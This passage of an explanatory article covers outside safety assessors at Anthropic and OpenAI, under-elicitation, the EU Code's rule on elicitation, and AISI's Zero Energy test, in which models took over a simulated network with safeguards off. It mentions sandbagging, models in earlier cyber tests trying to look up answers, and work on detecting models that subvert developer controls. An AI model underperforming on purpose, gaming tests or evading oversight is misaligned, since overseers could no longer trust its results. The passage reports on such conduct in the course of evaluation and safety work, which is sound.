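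*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes more of the terms. The METR team has roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto a publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

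METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, not just the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

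Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning on trust. This is a bigger problem than usual because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have chosen a different one. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

### OpenAI's four assessors

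On 16 November, a month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own agreement.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for models' attempts to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing and internal use, and check whether such attempts would be detectable. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

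Goodfire, which studies what happens inside neural networks, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access to OpenAI's models. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Its staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, along with the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can use some of their own tools and tests on these models. OpenAI approves the staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

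Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, so if it found that an unreleased model behaves much worse than a released one, the public report would cover only the released one. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see it.

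Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

### The case for restricting access and the case against

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because malicious actors could use some of the information and because some of it, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the information redacted from METR's November report could help other AI developers move faster. That is partly a commercial reason, but it can also be a safety reason if faster competitors would take less care.

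Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a weakness that an attacker could exploit. But OpenAI may have changed the system by the time the public reads a finding, in which case nobody outside the company can check how the old version behaved.

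Critics accept that some secrecy is necessary but think OpenAI keeps too much secret. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

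This objection applies to tools in particular. An evaluator who tests a model with the tools on an agreed list won't discover that one team has connected it to something else, unless someone tells them or they read about it in a document. According to NPR, OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, after the pilot.

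GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Transluce's six-week visit falls well short of continuous assessment. Longer stays would let evaluators notice when a company gives its internal agents a new tool, which a single visit could easily miss.

Giving a few evaluators more access still leaves everyone else on the lower tiers. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Another laboratory that doubts a public benchmark score can rerun the test, but it would need Anthropic's permission to repeat METR's work inside the company.

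## Safety tests that switch tools on

A researcher comparing two models can turn tools off to keep the comparison fair, but one testing whether a model could carry out a cyberattack has to turn them on, because an attacker will use every tool available. A model without tools can't connect to a computer network, so it would score zero on a test of breaking into one, however much it knew about networks.

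### Elicitation and under-elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Besides improving the tools, prompts and budgets, the evaluator may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on similar tasks. Under-elicitation is when this effort falls short and the model scores lower than it could have.

What a determined user could achieve is a maximum:

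capability for a user = max S(model, tools, harness, budget)

The maximum covers every setup the user could put together, so the evaluator's best score is a lower bound on it only if the user could build the evaluator's setup too. If the evaluator has something the user can't get, such as a model without its safeguards, the score may be higher than that user could reach.

A 2026 test by the consultancy Booz Allen is an example of under-elicitation. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished a test of breaking into a live network, but that a cheap harness then closed the gap between it and the other models. A government that relied on the original ranking could have worried about one model and overlooked others. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates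 the risk". The company sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when governments take the threat seriously, but its harness result fits what other researchers found on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3.

The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks its cyber tests may slightly underestimate open models, because it ran the models without tuning for the tests.

### What a tool is worth in training compute

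*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, published by Davidson and colleagues in December 2023, proposed a common scale for tools and other improvements. The scale is based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A tool's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute would have raised the score by the same amount.

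Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with compute C and no tool, and let P_tool(C) be its score with the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is the number *g* for which

P(*g* × C) = P_tool(C)

Suppose a model scores 40% without a tool and 55% with it. If a similar model trained with ten times the compute scores 55% without the tool, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 10. A tool that lowers the score has a gain below 1.

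Davidson and colleagues used published results, rather than new experiments, to estimate the gains from tool use, prompting, harnesses, ways of choosing among several answers, and better training data. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning a model to use a technique typically cost less than 1% of what the original training cost. Someone who cannot afford to train a larger model might therefore get a similar improvement by adding a tool.

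Toolformer, a 2023 model from Meta, shows where such a large number can come from. Its developers taught GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters, to call a calculator and other tools. On SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, GPT-J scored 5.2% and Toolformer scored 29.4%. GPT-3, which took roughly 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-J, scored 10.0%. By this rough calculation, Toolformer's training and tools together improved the score more than a twentyfold increase in training compute would. Most of the gain came from the tools, since Toolformer scored only 6.3% with them disabled.

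Such a figure, like the tool gain, applies only to the tasks used to measure it. The gain has no finite value for a task like looking up today's exchange rate, because no amount of training can teach a model a fact from after its training ended. Newer estimates are hard to make because leading companies now rarely publish how much compute they used. Booz Allen's result is a rougher version of the same comparison, in which a harness made up for the difference between a weaker model and a stronger one.

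### The EU's rule on tools

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a rule on elicitation in its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign must use state-of-the-art methods to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", for example by adapting the tools, the harness and the computing time. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test than it could.

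The Code sets two minimum standards for elicitation:

1. The evaluators must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under test.
2. The test must match "the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". Scaffolding here means the harness.

Expected use includes products the company is planning or considering. It also includes products that already use similar models, if the company knows about them and can't rule out the same use for its own model. A company that plans to put a model into a coding agent therefore can't rely on a test in which the model only answers questions.

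The European Commission describes the Code as voluntary. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, which EU law calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It doesn't apply to a hospital that uses a chatbot or a university that tests one. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies may use other means to show that they comply with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

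The rule applies to the full risk assessment that a company must complete before releasing a model. Lighter checks during development don't have to follow it, although OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face at that stage. A company could therefore follow the Code and still miss a danger that appears only when an unfinished model has tools.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight AI companies' practices against this rule. It lists, among others, flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per task in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

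### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The paper covers a test of three OpenAI models on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. The test gave the models tools and a lot of time.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has separate areas for corporate, management and research systems, along with automated protection on its machines. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier AISI ranges contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but in Zero Energy the models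 had to find a way in that nobody had planted.

Each model started on a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security-testing programs. The model could reach the simulated network but had no login details for it. It had to gain administrative control of the research area without human help. AISI gave the models no internet access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). That stopped them from looking up answers, as some had tried to do in earlier cyber tests, but it also removed a tool that real attackers have. The models built and repaired some of their own tools during the test, so they had more than the programs they started with.

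| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with the model's best run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The medians are a better guide to what a typical attempt takes.

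Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But even 78% would be a very high rate for a task that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never completed.

Sol's failures are harder to interpret. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A better harness greatly raised Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so its score of zero on Zero Energy is only weak evidence that it couldn't break in.

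Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse such work. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also made a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than it intended, so they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. We therefore can't tell from these runs how often the models would have succeeded from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

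Other conditions may have held the models back. They had no internet access and no human partner, and the small network gave them less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, which left little time to improve the prompts or the harness. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a fair description of the models' abilities in this environment but not of their chances against a company whose security staff are watching.

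### What the result means for an ordinary user

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in public use. A ChatGPT subscriber can't expect the public version to break into a company on request. OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version the institute tested, and with extra vetting for people who want broader access.

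OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve. One failure is far from a completed attack, which takes many steps and gives OpenAI more chances to notice. The company also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and a patient attacker might find a method that they don't include.

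An ordinary chat user also lacks the setup, which included a prepared computer, a connection to the target and software that could keep the model working for 15 hours. A capable developer could build much of this around the API. The safeguards matter more than the median cost of $168, which would not stop many attackers.

AISI's results support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical". A model can meet OpenAI's definition by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI also says the rating applies "with the right tools and access", so it describes what a model could do in a suitable setup, which most users don't have.

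### How much margin to leave

A test like Zero Energy can make everyday risk look larger than it is, because it measures only one step on the way to harm. In an invented example, a model succeeds in every run on a range, but only 1 in 20 would-be attackers gets past its safeguards, and defenders stop four in five of the resulting attacks. Only 1% of would-be attackers then succeed (0.05 × 1 × 0.2). A company that looked only at the 100% success rate on the range might impose such strict limits that security staff could no longer use the model to protect their own networks.

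This is a good reason to test the safeguards too. The EU Code requires such tests, including against people who try to get around the safeguards. It is a weaker reason to test the model with fewer tools, because safeguards can fail and the company needs to know what the model can do without them.

Testers also can't try tools that don't exist yet. Older models scored higher on GAIA with newer harnesses, without retraining. A release decision based only on the tools available at the time can therefore be out of date within months.

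The usual way to allow for later tools is to leave a safety margin. If a company would add stronger safeguards once a model succeeded at a dangerous task 50% of the time, and it expects later tools to raise that rate by 20 percentage points, it should add the safeguards at 30%. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues also call for margins. For instance, they want a company that argues a new model is no riskier than an older one to allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". An outline of a safety framework from METR (2025) lists both safety margins and state-of-the-art elicitation.

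Choosing the size of the margin is difficult. A margin of 20 points is workable, but one of 82 points, the amount a harness added to GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score, would put almost every model over the threshold. When gains can be that large, companies also need to retest models after release as new tools appear.

A company can accept a smaller margin if it can still act on what those later tests find. OpenAI can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, or withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The Decoder reports that open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones, an easier AISI range. If the same lag held for Zero Energy, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra's result in about April 2027, and its users could remove its safeguards.
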